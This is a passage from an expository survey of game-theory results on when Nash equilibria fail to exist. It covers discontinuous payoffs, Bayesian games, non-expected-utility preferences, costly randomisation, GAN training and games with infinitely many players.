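Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, questioned whether a model should fix in advance the payoffs at points where they jump. When two firms charge the same price, for example, game theory doesn't require indifferent customers to split evenly between them. Simon and Zame therefore made the sharing rule part of the solution. If the options are compact, and the payoffs at a jump may be any mixture of the payoffs that nearby choices approach, then some choice of those payoffs gives the game an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one.

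For the firms with unequal costs, the solution is to have everyone buy from A when the prices are equal. There is then an equilibrium in which both firms charge 2. A earns 100, and it would lose every customer by charging more and earn less by charging less. B cannot make a profit.

The Sion–Wolfe game has an equilibrium if we change the outcome of one tie. When the attacker sends everyone to the second field and the defender sends exactly half a unit to each, the two sides tie on the second field. If the defender wins that tie, the attacker can send everyone to the second field with probability 1/3 and everyone to the first with probability 2/3, while the defender splits evenly with probability 1/3 and sends everyone to the first field with probability 2/3. Each strategy is a best reply to the other, and the attacker's average payoff is 1/3.

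One objection is that the rule for ties may be a fixed part of the situation, as when an auction house settles ties by tossing a coin. Khan and colleagues argue that changing the rule means analysing a different game. They accept that the change is sometimes harmless, since Matthew Jackson and Jeroen Swinkels showed in 2005 that the rule for ties does not matter in a large class of auctions.

Another objection is that the method can produce solutions in which players make plainly bad choices. Adapting an example of Stinchcombe's, Khan and colleagues consider a player who chooses a number from 0 to 1. Choosing 0 gives a payoff of 2, and choosing any other number gives a payoff equal to that number. The player should choose 0. But the payoffs for choices near 0 approach 0, so the method allows the payoff for choosing 0 to be changed from 2 to 0. In the resulting "solution", the player chooses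 1 and gets 1.

Carmona and Podczeck (2018) showed in *The conditions in the existence results for discontinuous games* that neither Reny's set of conditions nor Simon and Zame's implies the other.

### Infinitely many states of information

In a Bayesian game, players have private information, such as how much a bidder values an object. This information can take infinitely many values even when each player has only two actions. Harsanyi showed in 1967 that a Bayesian game has an equilibrium if it has finitely many players, actions and possible states of the world.

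When there are infinitely many states, an equilibrium still exists if each player has finitely many actions and the players' information meets a condition from Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber. Any set of combinations of private information that would have probability zero if the players' information were independent must also have probability zero in the game. Roughly, one player's information must not determine another's too closely. In 2003 Robert Simon gave a three-player example that violates this condition and has ε-equilibria but no equilibrium.

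Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, found a game with two players and two actions, U and D, that has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/100. A state consists of a stage number and an endless sequence of fair coin flips. If we treat each piece of information a player might have as a separate agent, there is one agent for each state. One player's agents are at the odd stages and the other's at the even stages. Each agent's payoff depends on its own action, its first flip, and the action of the agent at the next stage whose sequence is the same with that first flip removed.

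| First flip | Own action | Next agent plays U | Next agent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | U | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | D | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tails | U | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tails | D | 1 | 0 |

An agent whose first flip is heads wants to match the next agent, and an agent whose first flip is tails wants to differ from them.

Almost no agents can mix in equilibrium. After heads, an agent is indifferent only if the next agent plays U with probability 0.3, and after tails only if that probability is 0.7. Each agent has two possible predecessors, one with heads and one with tails, so they cannot both be indifferent. The share of agents who mix at one stage is therefore at most half the share at the next stage, a quarter of the share at the stage after that, and so on, which means it must be zero.

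Almost every agent then plays U or D for certain, and its action is that of the agent 101 stages later, reversed once for each tails among its first 101 flips. Changing only the 101st flip reverses the agent's action, so a rule that uses only the first 100 flips predicts the action correctly exactly half the time. The same argument works for any finite number of flips. But a strategy must be measurable, which means here that a rule using finitely many flips can predict its actions as accurately as we like. No measurable strategies meet both requirements, so the game has no equilibrium. Hellman used an earlier game by Yehuda Levy to extend the conclusion to ε-equilibria.

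An equilibrium exists if strategies need not be measurable. In each group of linked agents, we can choose one agent's action arbitrarily and work out the others' actions from it. But this requires uncountably many arbitrary choices, and the players' expected payoffs from the resulting strategies are not well defined.

Unlike the failure in the Sion–Wolfe game, this one persists under small changes to the payoffs and to the agents' beliefs. But it depends on measuring an agent's possible gain after it receives its information. Hellman left open whether some game also lacks ε-equilibria when the gain is averaged over all the states.

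If the chain of agents stopped after a fixed number of stages, the game would be finite. The last agents would choose an action, and each earlier agent would match or reverse the action of the next. Economists often replace a game with a large finite number of states by an infinite one because it is easier to analyse, but Hellman warns that they cannot assume the infinite game has an equilibrium.

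## What if agents do not average over chances, or cannot randomise freely?

Even a game with two agents and two options each can lack an equilibrium if the agents do not value lotteries by their average payoff, or if randomising lowers their payoff. Nash's 1950 proof needs each agent's payoff to be linear in its own probabilities, so that the agent's best replies form a convex set.

Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, traces this linearity to four conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries. The first three are that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its rankings contain no cycles, and that they respond continuously to changes in the probabilities. Together they are enough to give every lottery a score that varies continuously with its probabilities. The fourth condition, independence, makes that score an average over the lottery's possible outcomes. If an agent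 prefers lottery A to lottery B, independence requires it to prefer a coin toss between A and any third lottery C to a coin toss between B and C, and the same for any other odds.

People often violate independence. Crawford cites an experiment by Coombs and Huang, who asked people to rank two lotteries and a random mixture of the two. Forty-five per cent of the rankings were inconsistent with averaging. Of those, 59 per cent fitted a taste for mixing and 41 per cent a distaste for it.

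Nash's theorem still holds when agents like mixing. If an agent finds any mixture of two lotteries at least as good as the worse of the two, its payoff is quasi-concave in its own probabilities, and Kakutani's theorem still applies. Nash's theorem can fail when agents have strictly quasi-convex preferences, which means they find a mixture of two equally good lotteries worse than either.

### Agents who dislike randomising

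Suppose two players each choose left or right. The second pays the first 4 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. If both players judge gambles by their average payoff, the only equilibrium is for each to choose left with probability 1/5.

Now suppose the first player is a pessimist who values a gamble by taking each unit of money, squaring the chance of winning at least that much, and adding up the results. A certain win of 4 is still worth 4, but an even chance of winning 4 is worth 1 instead of 2. If the second player chooses left with probability q, left is worth 4q² to the pessimist and right is worth (1 − q)². These are equal at q = 1/3, where each is worth 4/9. A fifty-fifty mixture then wins at least 1 with probability 1/2 and wins 4 with probability 1/6. The first unit contributes 1/4 and the other three contribute 1/36 each, so the mixture is worth 1/3,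 less than either choice alone.

The pessimist will therefore never randomise. But whether it always chooses left or always chooses right, the second player will choose the opposite side, and the pessimist would then rather switch to match, so the game has no equilibrium.

Crawford proved this for every game of this form with two unequal prizes, provided that at least one player has strictly quasi-convex preferences and both prefer a higher chance of the larger prize. According to *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, Ritzberger showed more generally that mixed equilibria disappear when players distort probabilities by outcome rank in a risk-averse way, as the pessimist does.

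The equilibrium still exists when the prizes are equal, as in ordinary matching pennies. When the second player chooses left half the time, the first wins half the time whatever it does, so randomising adds no uncertainty. But Crawford thinks such games are extremely rare.

Crawford's remedy is to look for an equilibrium in the players' beliefs instead of their strategies. In an **equilibrium in beliefs**, each player's belief about the other gives positive probability only to best replies to the other's own belief. In the example, the pessimist believes that the second player will choose left with probability 1/3, which makes left and right equally good for the pessimist. The second player believes that the pessimist will choose left with probability 1/5, which makes its own options equally good. The pessimist picks one side, and the 1/5 describes only the second player's uncertainty.

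Every finite game whose players have continuous preferences has an equilibrium in beliefs. To prove this, Crawford altered each player's preferences so that a mixture of equally good strategies counts as no worse than the strategies themselves, then applied the standard existence theorem to the altered game. For agents who average over chances or like mixing, these equilibria are the same as Nash's, but they are interpreted as beliefs, as Harsanyi favoured. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) extends earlier results on when players' beliefs will form such an equilibrium to cover many agents who do not average over chances.

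For the pessimist, though, the remedy gives up part of what Nash's definition guarantees. The beliefs are stable, but the actions may not be, because the remedy does not determine which side the pessimist chooses, and the second player might want to change its own choice if it found out. Nash's "mass action" interpretation avoids this weakness. If one in five of the pessimists always choose left, and one in three of the participants they meet always do too, nobody randomises and nobody gains by changing.

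### Strict priorities

Preferences can violate continuity as well as independence. Suppose that in matching pennies the first player wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ. The first player chooses the strategy with the best chance of winning and breaks ties in favour of tails.

| Second player shows heads | First player's best reply | Second player's best reply to that |
|---|---|---|
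| More than half the time | Always heads | Always tails |
| Less than half the time | Always tails | Always heads |
| Exactly half the time | Always tails | Always heads |

No row leads back to its own starting point, so there is no equilibrium. In the last row, the first player wins half the time whatever it shows, so it shows tails, which it prefers.

Each set of best replies here contains a single strategy and so is convex, unlike the pessimist's. But the best replies lack the closed graph that Kakutani's theorem requires. Always showing heads is the best reply to an opponent who shows heads with probability 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, but not to one who shows heads with the limiting probability of 0.5.

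A small money cost does not cause this problem. Suppose the players win or lose 1, and showing heads costs the first player 0.04. If the second player shows heads with probability p, heads earns the first player 2p − 1 − 0.04 and tails earns 1 − 2p. These are equal at p = 0.51, so the game has an equilibrium in which the second player shows heads 51 per cent of the time and the first does so half the time. With a smaller cost, p is closer to 0.5.

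A player who pays 0.04 would give up a small enough chance of winning to avoid paying, but the player with strict priorities would not give up any chance of winning, however small, to show tails. Expected-utility theory rules out such preferences with the Archimedean axiom. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, the axiom requires that some lottery between A and C, with a small enough chance of A, is worse than B. The player with strict priorities prefers winning with heads to losing with tails, and losing with tails to losing with heads. Yet this player prefers every lottery between winning with heads and losing with heads to losing with tails, however small the chance of winning.

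Fishburn (1971), in *On the Foundations of Game Theory*, used a game of this kind to correct a mistake that had lasted for years. Thrall had concluded that preferences without the Archimedean axiom were "perfectly satisfactory for game theory", and Fishburn admitted to having shared the illusion. In the matching pennies game, showing heads half the time still gives each player the best guarantee. But these two strategies no longer form an equilibrium, as they would under the minimax theorem. Fishburn also found games in which one or both players have no strategy with a best guarantee.

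Fishburn concluded that game theory without the axiom is "rather barren", but the failure in matching pennies is mild. If both players show heads half the time, the first player cannot improve its chance of winning and can gain only on the criterion it uses to break ties.

### Randomising at a price

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) lets players choose computer programs instead of strategies and makes each player's payoff depend partly on the computation their program uses. In its version of rock-paper-scissors, a win adds 1 to the payoff and a loss subtracts 1. Running a program subtracts 1 if it always makes the same choice and 2 if it randomises.

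This game has no equilibrium. A mixture cannot earn more on average than its best option, so a player who randomises could switch to that option, do at least as well in the game and avoid the extra penalty of 1. Both players must therefore make fixed choices, but then at least one of them would gain by switching to the option that beats the other's. The same argument works for any extra penalty for randomising, however small. If the extra penalty is only 0.01, though, mixing the three options equally is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01, meaning that neither player can gain more than 0.01 by switching.

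The game can fail to have an equilibrium even when randomising is free up to a limit. Suppose a program's first 10,000 steps are free and it randomises by tossing a fair coin. A program that makes at most T tosses has 2ᵀ equally likely sequences, so every probability it produces is a whole number divided by 2ᵀ, which can never be exactly 1/3. Two tosses give four equally likely results, so a program can assign three to rock, paper and scissors and toss again on the fourth. This makes the three moves equally likely, but no fixed number of tosses is always enough to finish. If the program stops after 10,000 tosses and plays rock, the opponent can gain only about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ on average by exploiting the bias.

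Halpern and Pass gave two sets of conditions that restore an exact equilibrium:

- **All computation is free.** Players have finitely many possible actions and pieces of private information, and a computer can calculate the payoffs and probabilities to any accuracy. Nash's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium, but its probabilities might be numbers that no program can calculate. The proof writes the conditions for equilibrium as finitely many polynomial inequalities, and a theorem of Alfred Tarski implies that they have a computable solution.
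- **Only randomising is free.** Players choose among finitely many deterministic programs, which may be costly to run, and choosing between them at random adds no cost. Each program then counts as one option in a finite game, with its running cost included in the payoff. The payoff of a mixture is again an average.

So Nash's theorem fails because of a penalty for randomising, not a penalty for thinking. Halpern and Pass note that the assumption of no such penalty is easy to justify if a mixed strategy represents other players' beliefs, as in Crawford's remedy, because then nobody has to randomise.

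Repeating a game does not spare players the effort of randomising. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) found that in equilibrium, players of a repeated two-player zero-sum game like matching pennies need an amount of randomness that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But this assumes that opponents can exploit any pattern. Halpern and Pass show that a short random seed is enough if a program can stretch it into a sequence that takes the opponent too much computation to predict. They suggest a similar explanation for professional tennis players, who Walker and Wooders found switch the side of their serve more often than random play would. A receiver may lose more by concentrating on the pattern than they could gain from exploiting it.

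Counting computation against a player's payoff can also create equilibria. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, self-interested players never cooperate if computation doesn't affect their payoffs. Suppose instead that using memory slightly reduces a player's payoff, and each player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's previous move. The best way to exploit this rule is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which requires remembering the round number. In Halpern and Pass's version, defecting in the last round gains 2. If there are 100 rounds and each is worth 95 per cent of the one before, that gain is worth about 0.012 at the start, so a deduction of 0.012 for memory is enough to make copying an equilibrium.

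### Strategies that are settings of a trained model

An agent's strategy can also be the settings of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers that training adjusts. The agent's payoff need not be concave, or even quasi-concave, in these numbers. The hider on the one-kilometre road had a simpler version of this problem, since its payoff could peak at both ends.

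A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator scores how real each item looks. The generator is trained to get high scores for its output, while the discriminator is trained to score real data higher. If the generator can reproduce the distribution of the real data exactly, there is an equilibrium in which it does so and every item gets the same score. In practice, designers restrict the generator to make training more stable, and it usually cannot match the data exactly.

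Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that several standard kinds of GAN can then have no equilibrium. In one case, the real data are numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of, say, 2. The generator can produce a bell curve centred anywhere, but with a standard deviation of at most 1. The scores can change by at most 1 when the data change by 1.

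Because the game is zero-sum, the generator's strategy in any equilibrium must be the one with the best guarantee. That strategy is the curve closest to the data, centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. Numbers far from 0 are then more likely to be real, so the discriminator's best reply is to score each number by its distance from 0. But against that rule, the generator would do better by moving its whole curve away from 0, and the further the better, so there is no equilibrium. If the real data are instead narrower than anything the generator can produce, this kind of GAN does have an equilibrium.

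Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard network designs on two sets of images, handwritten digits and celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. They then froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for another 10,000 steps. If the networks had been at an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective. In all six experiments its objective improved quickly, and the quality of its pictures collapsed. The networks had reached a useful result that was not an equilibrium, and it lasted only while both kept adjusting.

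They proposed a "proximal" equilibrium, in which a generator is tested against a discriminator that can adjust in response, with a penalty that grows with the size of the adjustment. They proved that, for the type of GAN in the bell-curve example, the generator closest to the data is part of such an equilibrium.

*On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) compares the alternatives when payoffs are non-concave. Where Glicksberg's theorem applies, a mixed equilibrium exists, but it may require a lottery over infinitely many versions of a network. Finding a mixed equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

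A weaker goal is a first-order local equilibrium, in which no agent can improve by following the slope of its payoff at its current settings. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2023) explains that one always exists if payoffs are smooth and the settings form a compact, convex set. If every agent takes a step up its own slope and stays within its set, this map is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem gives it a fixed point. But when the seeker stands exactly where the hider is, the slope of the hider's payoff is zero, so this counts as a local equilibrium even though the hider could not be in a worse place.

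Local equilibria are also hard to find. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that the problem is PPAD-complete even for two-player zero-sum games. A single agent that keeps improving its payoff makes measurable progress, but two opposed agents can cycle through the same strategies, as in matching pennies.

Cai and colleagues therefore turned to joint lotteries. In a Φ-equilibrium, each agent has a list of permitted changes, such as "increase this setting by 0.1", and no agent can raise its average payoff by applying one of its changes to whatever the lottery chooses for it. If the lists are finite, agents can reach an approximate Φ-equilibrium with a fast learning rule, without knowing each other's payoffs. If the lists contain all changes up to a small size δ, an efficient algorithm can limit the possible gains to the order of δ², but doing substantially better is NP-hard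 even for a single agent.

More recent results that guarantee more than this have mostly still assumed some form of concavity. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) studies games whose strategies are model parameters, and its guarantee of a pure equilibrium also requires quasi-concave payoffs. *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (2025) shows that gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, leads to a more demanding kind of joint lottery than earlier theory had established, but only in games with concave payoffs. Brandt and Tardos write in *Computer Science*, part of a 2026 volume on the first century of game theory, that "very little progress has been made" on non-concave payoffs.

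## What if there are infinitely many agents?

Nash's theorem also assumes finitely many players. Suppose instead that the players form an endless list, like successive generations with no last one, and that each still has finitely many options. Whether an equilibrium exists then depends on how much the players far down the list can affect everyone else.

### When distant players hardly matter

In 1969 the game theorist Bezalel Peleg proved that an equilibrium exists for any number of players, even infinitely many, if each has finitely many options and payoffs are continuous. With infinitely many players, continuity means that for any tolerance, such as 0.01, the choices of some finite group determine a player's payoff to within that tolerance, whatever everyone else does. For example, if player n can change anyone else's payoff by at most 1/2ⁿ, the players after the tenth can together change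 it by less than 1/1,000.

For an infinite list of players, we can derive the result from Nash's theorem. Suppose only the first n players choose, and everyone after them is fixed at some default option. This is a finite game, so it has an equilibrium. Repeating this for every n gives an infinite sequence of equilibria. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, we can pick a subsequence along which each player's probabilities approach a limit.

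These limits form an equilibrium. Suppose some player could gain 0.1 by deviating. A finite group of players determines that player's payoff to within 0.01, and far enough along the subsequence the group's probabilities are close to their limits. The player could then also gain by deviating in one of the finite games, which is impossible because the players in those games are in equilibrium.

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2025), in *All Games Have Equilibria in Finitely Additive Strategies*, use larger and larger finite groups in a similar way, and point out that the default option can affect the result. Suppose each player chooses left or right and gets 1 for matching the next player on the list. If the default is left, the last player who can choose will choose left, and so will the one before, and so on back to player 1. If the default is right, everyone chooses right. Both outcomes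 are equilibria of the endless game, and which one we reach depends on the default assigned to the players outside each finite game. Khan and colleagues compare this dependence to what economists call "animal spirits" or "sun spots", which are shifts in mood or belief that change the outcome without changing the payoffs.

Salonen (2010) proved in *On the existence of Nash equilibria in large games* that an equilibrium also exists if each agent's options form a compact set and payoffs are continuous. This result combines Peleg's theorem with Glicksberg's theorem for finitely many agents.

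### Peleg's game without an equilibrium

Peleg also found a game that has no equilibrium because its payoffs are not continuous. Each player on an endless list chooses 0 or 1, with these payoffs:

| | Finitely many players choose 1 | Infinitely many players choose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose 1** | 1 | −1 |
| **Choose 0** | 0 | 0 |

Every player wants to choose 1 as long as only finitely many players do. The choices of any finite group, even the first million players, can't determine whether this condition holds, because it depends on what the rest choose.

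There is no equilibrium in pure strategies. If finitely many players choose 1, everyone else would gain by joining them, since one more player leaves the number finite. If infinitely many choose 1, each of them would gain by switching to 0.

Randomising doesn't help here, although it solves this kind of problem in matching pennies by making each player uncertain about the other. Let p be the probability that only finitely many players choose 1. Choosing 1 then gives an average payoff of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and choosing 0 gives 0. A player is willing to randomise only if p is 1/2, but when players randomise independently, p can only be 0 or 1.

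This follows from Andrey Kolmogorov's 0–1 law, by which every tail event has probability 0 or 1 if the players choose independently. A tail event is an event that no finite number of players can affect, such as "infinitely many players choose 1". To see why the law holds, consider a tail event E. The first ten players' choices don't affect E and are independent of everyone else's, so E is independent of them. The same is true for any finite number of players, and it follows that E is independent of all the choices together. But those choices determine whether E happens, so E is independent of itself. The probability of E therefore equals its own square, so it must be 0 or 1.

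Suppose, for example, that each player n independently chooses 1 with probability 1/2ⁿ. These probabilities add up to 1, so it is certain that only finitely many players will choose 1. If player n instead chooses 1 with probability 1/n, the probabilities add up to infinity, so it is certain that infinitely many will. Whenever players choose independently, the probability that infinitely many choose 1 is either 0 or 1.

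There are therefore two cases to check:

- **p = 1.** Choosing 1 is certain to pay 1, so every player chooses 1. But then infinitely many players choose 1, so p = 0.
- **p = 0.** Choosing 1 is certain to pay −1, so every player chooses 0. But then nobody chooses 1, so p = 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the game has no equilibrium. The equilibria of the finite games from the proof above don't converge to one either. If the default is 0, the first n players all choose 1. As n grows, their strategies approach "everyone chooses 1", where everyone gets −1. If the default is 1, the limit is "everyone chooses 0", where everyone would rather choose 1. An equilibrium does exist if players may randomise with probabilities that are only finitely additive, as Khan and colleagues propose.

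In a game with finitely many players, the number who choose 1 is always finite, so everyone chooses 1 and gets 1. The failure comes from a distinction between finite and infinite numbers that does not arise in an actual population.

### Do approximate equilibria exist?

Rachmilevitch (2013), in *Symmetry, equilibria, and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players*, wrote that Peleg's game also has no ε-equilibrium when ε is small. Whether this is true depends on how ε-equilibrium is defined. If every player chooses 1 with probability 0.01, then with probability 1 infinitely many players choose 1, and each player gets −0.01 on average. Nobody can gain more than 0.01 by changing strategy, so this is an ε-equilibrium in the usual sense, with ε = 0.01.

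But each player in it occasionally makes a choice that is a full point worse than the alternative. *A note on discontinuity and approximate equilibria in games* (Rachmilevitch, 2020) refers to a perfect ε-equilibrium, in which no agent ever uses an option more than ε worse than its best one. Peleg's game has no perfect ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1. The worse option is always worse by 1, so every agent would always have to choose its best option, and the two cases above rule that out.

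Other games do not have even the usual kind of ε-equilibrium. Voorneveld (2010), in *The possibility of impossible stairways*, constructed a class of games without equilibria. *Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2021) describes one of these games, in which every player wants to be in the minority. A player who chooses 0 gets a payoff of 1 if more than half of the players choose 1, and a player who chooses 1 gets a payoff of 1 if at most half do. Otherwise the payoff is 0. The share of players who choose 1 is the value that the share among the first n players approaches as n grows or, if that share never settles, the highest value it keeps approaching.

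Whether more than half choose 1 is a tail event, so its probability is 0 or 1. Suppose it is certain that at most half do. Choosing 1 then pays 1 and choosing 0 pays nothing, so in an ε-equilibrium each player must choose 1 with probability at least 1 − ε, which is above 1/2 if ε is below 1/2. By the law of large numbers, more than half of the players then choose 1, a contradiction. The opposite case fails in the same way. The best approximation to an equilibrium is for everyone to toss a fair coin, which gives each player 1/2 on average, while always choosing 1 would give 1.

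With 101 players, tossing coins is an exact equilibrium, because each side is equally likely to be the minority and a player on either side wins about 46 per cent of the time. With infinitely many players, the share who choose 1 is certain to be exactly half. The rule for ties then makes 1 the winning choice, so the players are no longer indifferent.

### One discontinuous payoff is enough

In Peleg's game, every player's payoff is discontinuous, and the proof that no equilibrium exists uses the 0–1 law. Rachmilevitch (2013) found a game without an equilibrium in which only player 1's payoff is discontinuous and the proof is elementary. Choosing 0 always gives a payoff of 0. For player 1, choosing 1 gives 1, unless all the other players choose 1, in which case it gives −1. For any other player, choosing 1 gives 1 if all the earlier players chose 1, and −1 if any of them chose 0. Every player's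 payoff except player 1's therefore depends on only finitely many other players.

Player 1 cannot choose 1 for certain in equilibrium. Player 2 would then choose 1, as would player 3, and so on, and player 1 would get −1. Nor can player 1 choose 0 for certain, because everyone else would also choose 0, and player 1 could get 1 by switching to 1.

So player 1 must choose 1 with some probability q between 0 and 1. Some other player must then sometimes choose 0, because otherwise player 1 would strictly prefer 0. Consider the first such player after player 1. Every player in between always chooses 1, so the probability that everyone earlier chose 1 is q. This player's expected payoff from choosing 1 is therefore 2q − 1. Since the player sometimes chooses 0, q is at most 1/2.

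- If q is below 1/2, this player always chooses 0. Player 1 then knows that the others will not all choose 1, and so would always choose 1 instead of randomising.
- If q is exactly 1/2, this player may randomise. But the next player then faces a chance below 1/2 that everyone earlier chose 1, and so always chooses 0. Again, player 1 would stop randomising.

If the list stopped at player 100, there would be an equilibrium in which players 1 and 100 each choose 1 half the time and players 2 to 99 always choose 1. Player 100's randomising keeps player 1 indifferent, and there is no later player to react to it. In an endless list, every player has someone after them, so nobody can take player 100's role.

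This game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0. With ε = 0.01, the first 69 players each choose 1 with probability 0.99, and everyone after them chooses 0. Player 1 knows that some of the others will choose 0, so choosing 1 is best, and choosing it only 99 per cent of the time lowers the player's expected payoff by 0.01. The chance that all the earlier players chose 1 falls from each of these players to the next. For player 69 it is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50.5 per cent, which is just enough to make 1 the better choice. For player 70 it is about 49.98 per cent, so 0 is better.

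These lapses are essential, so the game has no perfect ε-equilibrium when ε is small. Player 1 would randomise only if the chance that all the others choose 1 were close to 1/2. Every other player must then choose 1 at least some of the time, and will do so only if the chance that everyone earlier, including player 1, chose 1 never falls much below 1/2. Both conditions can hold only if player 1 almost always chooses 1. But then player 2 and everyone after always choose 1, so the chance that all the others choose 1 is 100 per cent rather than close to 1/2. Rachmilevitch's 2020 note showed that a game of this kind can lack a perfect ε-equilibrium. In that game, one player's payoff is discontinuous at a single point, and every other player's payoff depends on finitely many choices.

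### Games in which all players are alike

In the elementary game, players have different roles. Rachmilevitch also considered symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs, and each cares how many others choose an option but not who they are. Rachmilevitch proved that if such a game has perfect ε-equilibria for every ε, and an agent's payoff stays the same when finitely many others change their choices, then the game also has an exact equilibrium in pure strategies. Ordinary ε-equilibria are not enough. Peleg's game is symmetric, meets the payoff condition and has ordinary ε-equilibria for every ε, but it has no equilibrium.

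By the 0–1 law, each option in a perfect ε-equilibrium is either certain to be chosen by infinitely many players or certain not to be. Suppose A and B are the options that infinitely many players choose. Only finitely many players then choose anything else, and these exceptions do not matter, so each player might as well face the fixed pattern A, B, A, B and so on. Some players use A and some use B, so both options are within ε of the best reply to this pattern, and the players can follow it without randomising. There are only finitely many sets of options, so one set must work for arbitrarily small values of ε, and its pattern is an exact equilibrium.

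The condition about finite changes is necessary. Suppose we alter Peleg's game so that when k players choose 1, each of them gets 1/(1 + k) instead of 1. The game still has no equilibrium, because choosing 1 gives a player more than 0 if finitely many do it and −1 otherwise. But if the first 100 players choose 1 and everyone else chooses 0, the 100 get 1/101 each, and anyone who joined them would get only 1/102, so this is a perfect ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01.

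### Shared interests and the worst outcome

Some simple facts about finite games can fail when there are infinitely many agents, even if an equilibrium exists. One such fact concerns agents who always receive the same payoff. Suppose that in a finite game each agent has an option that never lowers the shared payoff, whatever the others do. Starting from any outcome, we can switch the agents to that option one at a time without lowering the payoff, so the final outcome is at least as good as any other.

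Voorneveld showed that with infinitely many agents this outcome can be the worst. For example, suppose each agent chooses 0 or 1. Everyone gets 0 if infinitely many agents choose 1, and 2 − 1/(k + 1) if exactly k do, so the shared payoff is 1 if nobody chooses 1, 1.5 if one agent does and 1.9 if nine do. Switching from 0 to 1 raises everyone's payoff if finitely many others choose 1, and makes no difference if infinitely many do. But if every agent chooses 1, they all get 0, the lowest payoff in the game. No agent can raise the payoff by switching back alone, because infinitely many others would still choose 1.

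These agents have no conflict of interest, unlike those in the contribution game. The finite argument fails because no sequence of single switches leads from "finitely many choose 1" to "everyone chooses 1". In an earlier version of the work, Voorneveld's *The Possibility of Impossible Stairways and Greener Grass* (2007), the best outcome occurs when all agents choose the option that is never better for them.

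Voorneveld also found that two games can have entirely different best equilibria even if every change by a single agent has the same effect in both. Suppose that in one game everyone gets 1 if finitely many agents choose 1, and 0 otherwise. In the other, everyone gets 1 if infinitely many agents choose 1, and 0 otherwise. No agent's switch changes any payoff in either game, so every list of strategies is an equilibrium in both. But the equilibria that give everyone 1 in one game give everyone 0 in the other. In a finite game where all agents get the same payoff, the effects of single switches would determine the payoffs up to an added constant, because a series of such switches can lead from any outcome to any other.

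### Why repetition helps

The minority game has no ε-equilibrium for ε below 1/2, but it has an exact equilibrium if the players repeat it forever and care only about the long run. In the version that Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues describe, a player wins the repeated game by being in the minority in all but finitely many rounds. Suppose player n chooses 0 for the first n rounds and 1 in every round after that. Then only finitely many players choose 1 in any given round, so 1 is the minority choice and player n is in the minority from round n + 1 onwards. Everyone wins the repeated game, so nobody can do better. The same strategies work in a repeated version of Peleg's game if players care about their long-run average payoff, since each gets 1 in all but finitely many rounds.

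Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2022) proved a general theorem of this kind in *Existence of equilibria in repeated games with long-run payoffs*. If each player on an endless list has finitely many options, and payoffs depend only on the long run, meaning that changing the choices in finitely many rounds never changes a payoff, then the repeated game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0. A long-run average meets this condition, but the payoffs in the repeated contribution game do not, because in that game a unit now is worth more than a unit later.

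The payoffs in this theorem, like those in Peleg's game, depend on tail events, but the tail consists of late rounds instead of distant players. The proof takes advantage of the fact that early rounds do not count:

- **Only finitely many players choose in each round.** Player n loses nothing by using a default option in the first n rounds. Each round is therefore a finite game among the players who have already joined, and Nash's theorem gives it an equilibrium. The payoffs in these finite games are estimates of what each player can still secure, which the proof builds with a method that Donald Martin developed for two-player games.
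- **A fixed sequence of choices is good enough for everyone.** Each player has a punishment level, the highest payoff that the player can defend against whatever the others do. If the players follow the equilibria of the finite games, each is certain to get at least this level, minus a small margin. Because an endless list of certainties is also certain, at least one definite sequence of choices gives every player that much.
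- **Punishment keeps the players to the sequence.** If one player departs from it, the others switch to strategies that hold that player close to the punishment level for ever after.

A player who departs from the sequence gains nothing from the rounds before the punishment starts, because finitely many rounds do not affect the payoff. For the same reason, the punishment level is the same after any history. Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs*, show how this limits the gain from departing. For example, if the sequence gives a player 0.70 and the others can hold that player to 0.71, the player can gain at most 0.01 by departing.

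Only finitely many players ever need to randomise in the same round, whether the group is following the sequence or punishing. In the one-shot minority game, infinitely many independent choices left no uncertainty about which side would win.

An exact equilibrium need not exist even with a single player. Suppose the player chooses 0 or 1 in each round and the payoff is the long-run share of 1s, unless that share is 100 per cent, in which case the payoff is 0. Choosing 1 in 99 rounds out of 100 gives a payoff of 0.99, and any higher share below 100 per cent gives more, but no strategy gives 1, so no strategy is best.

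The theorem relies on payoffs that ignore any finite number of rounds. In the minority game, the millionth player spends a million rounds on the losing side, which would lower their payoff if those rounds counted. We cannot simply drop this condition, because if only the first round counted, the repeated minority game would be the one-shot game, which has no ε-equilibrium for small ε. Flesch and Solan call it a "challenging and largely uncharted question" whether ε-equilibria exist for more general payoffs, even when the number of players is finite.

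## What if there are so many agents that no single one matters?

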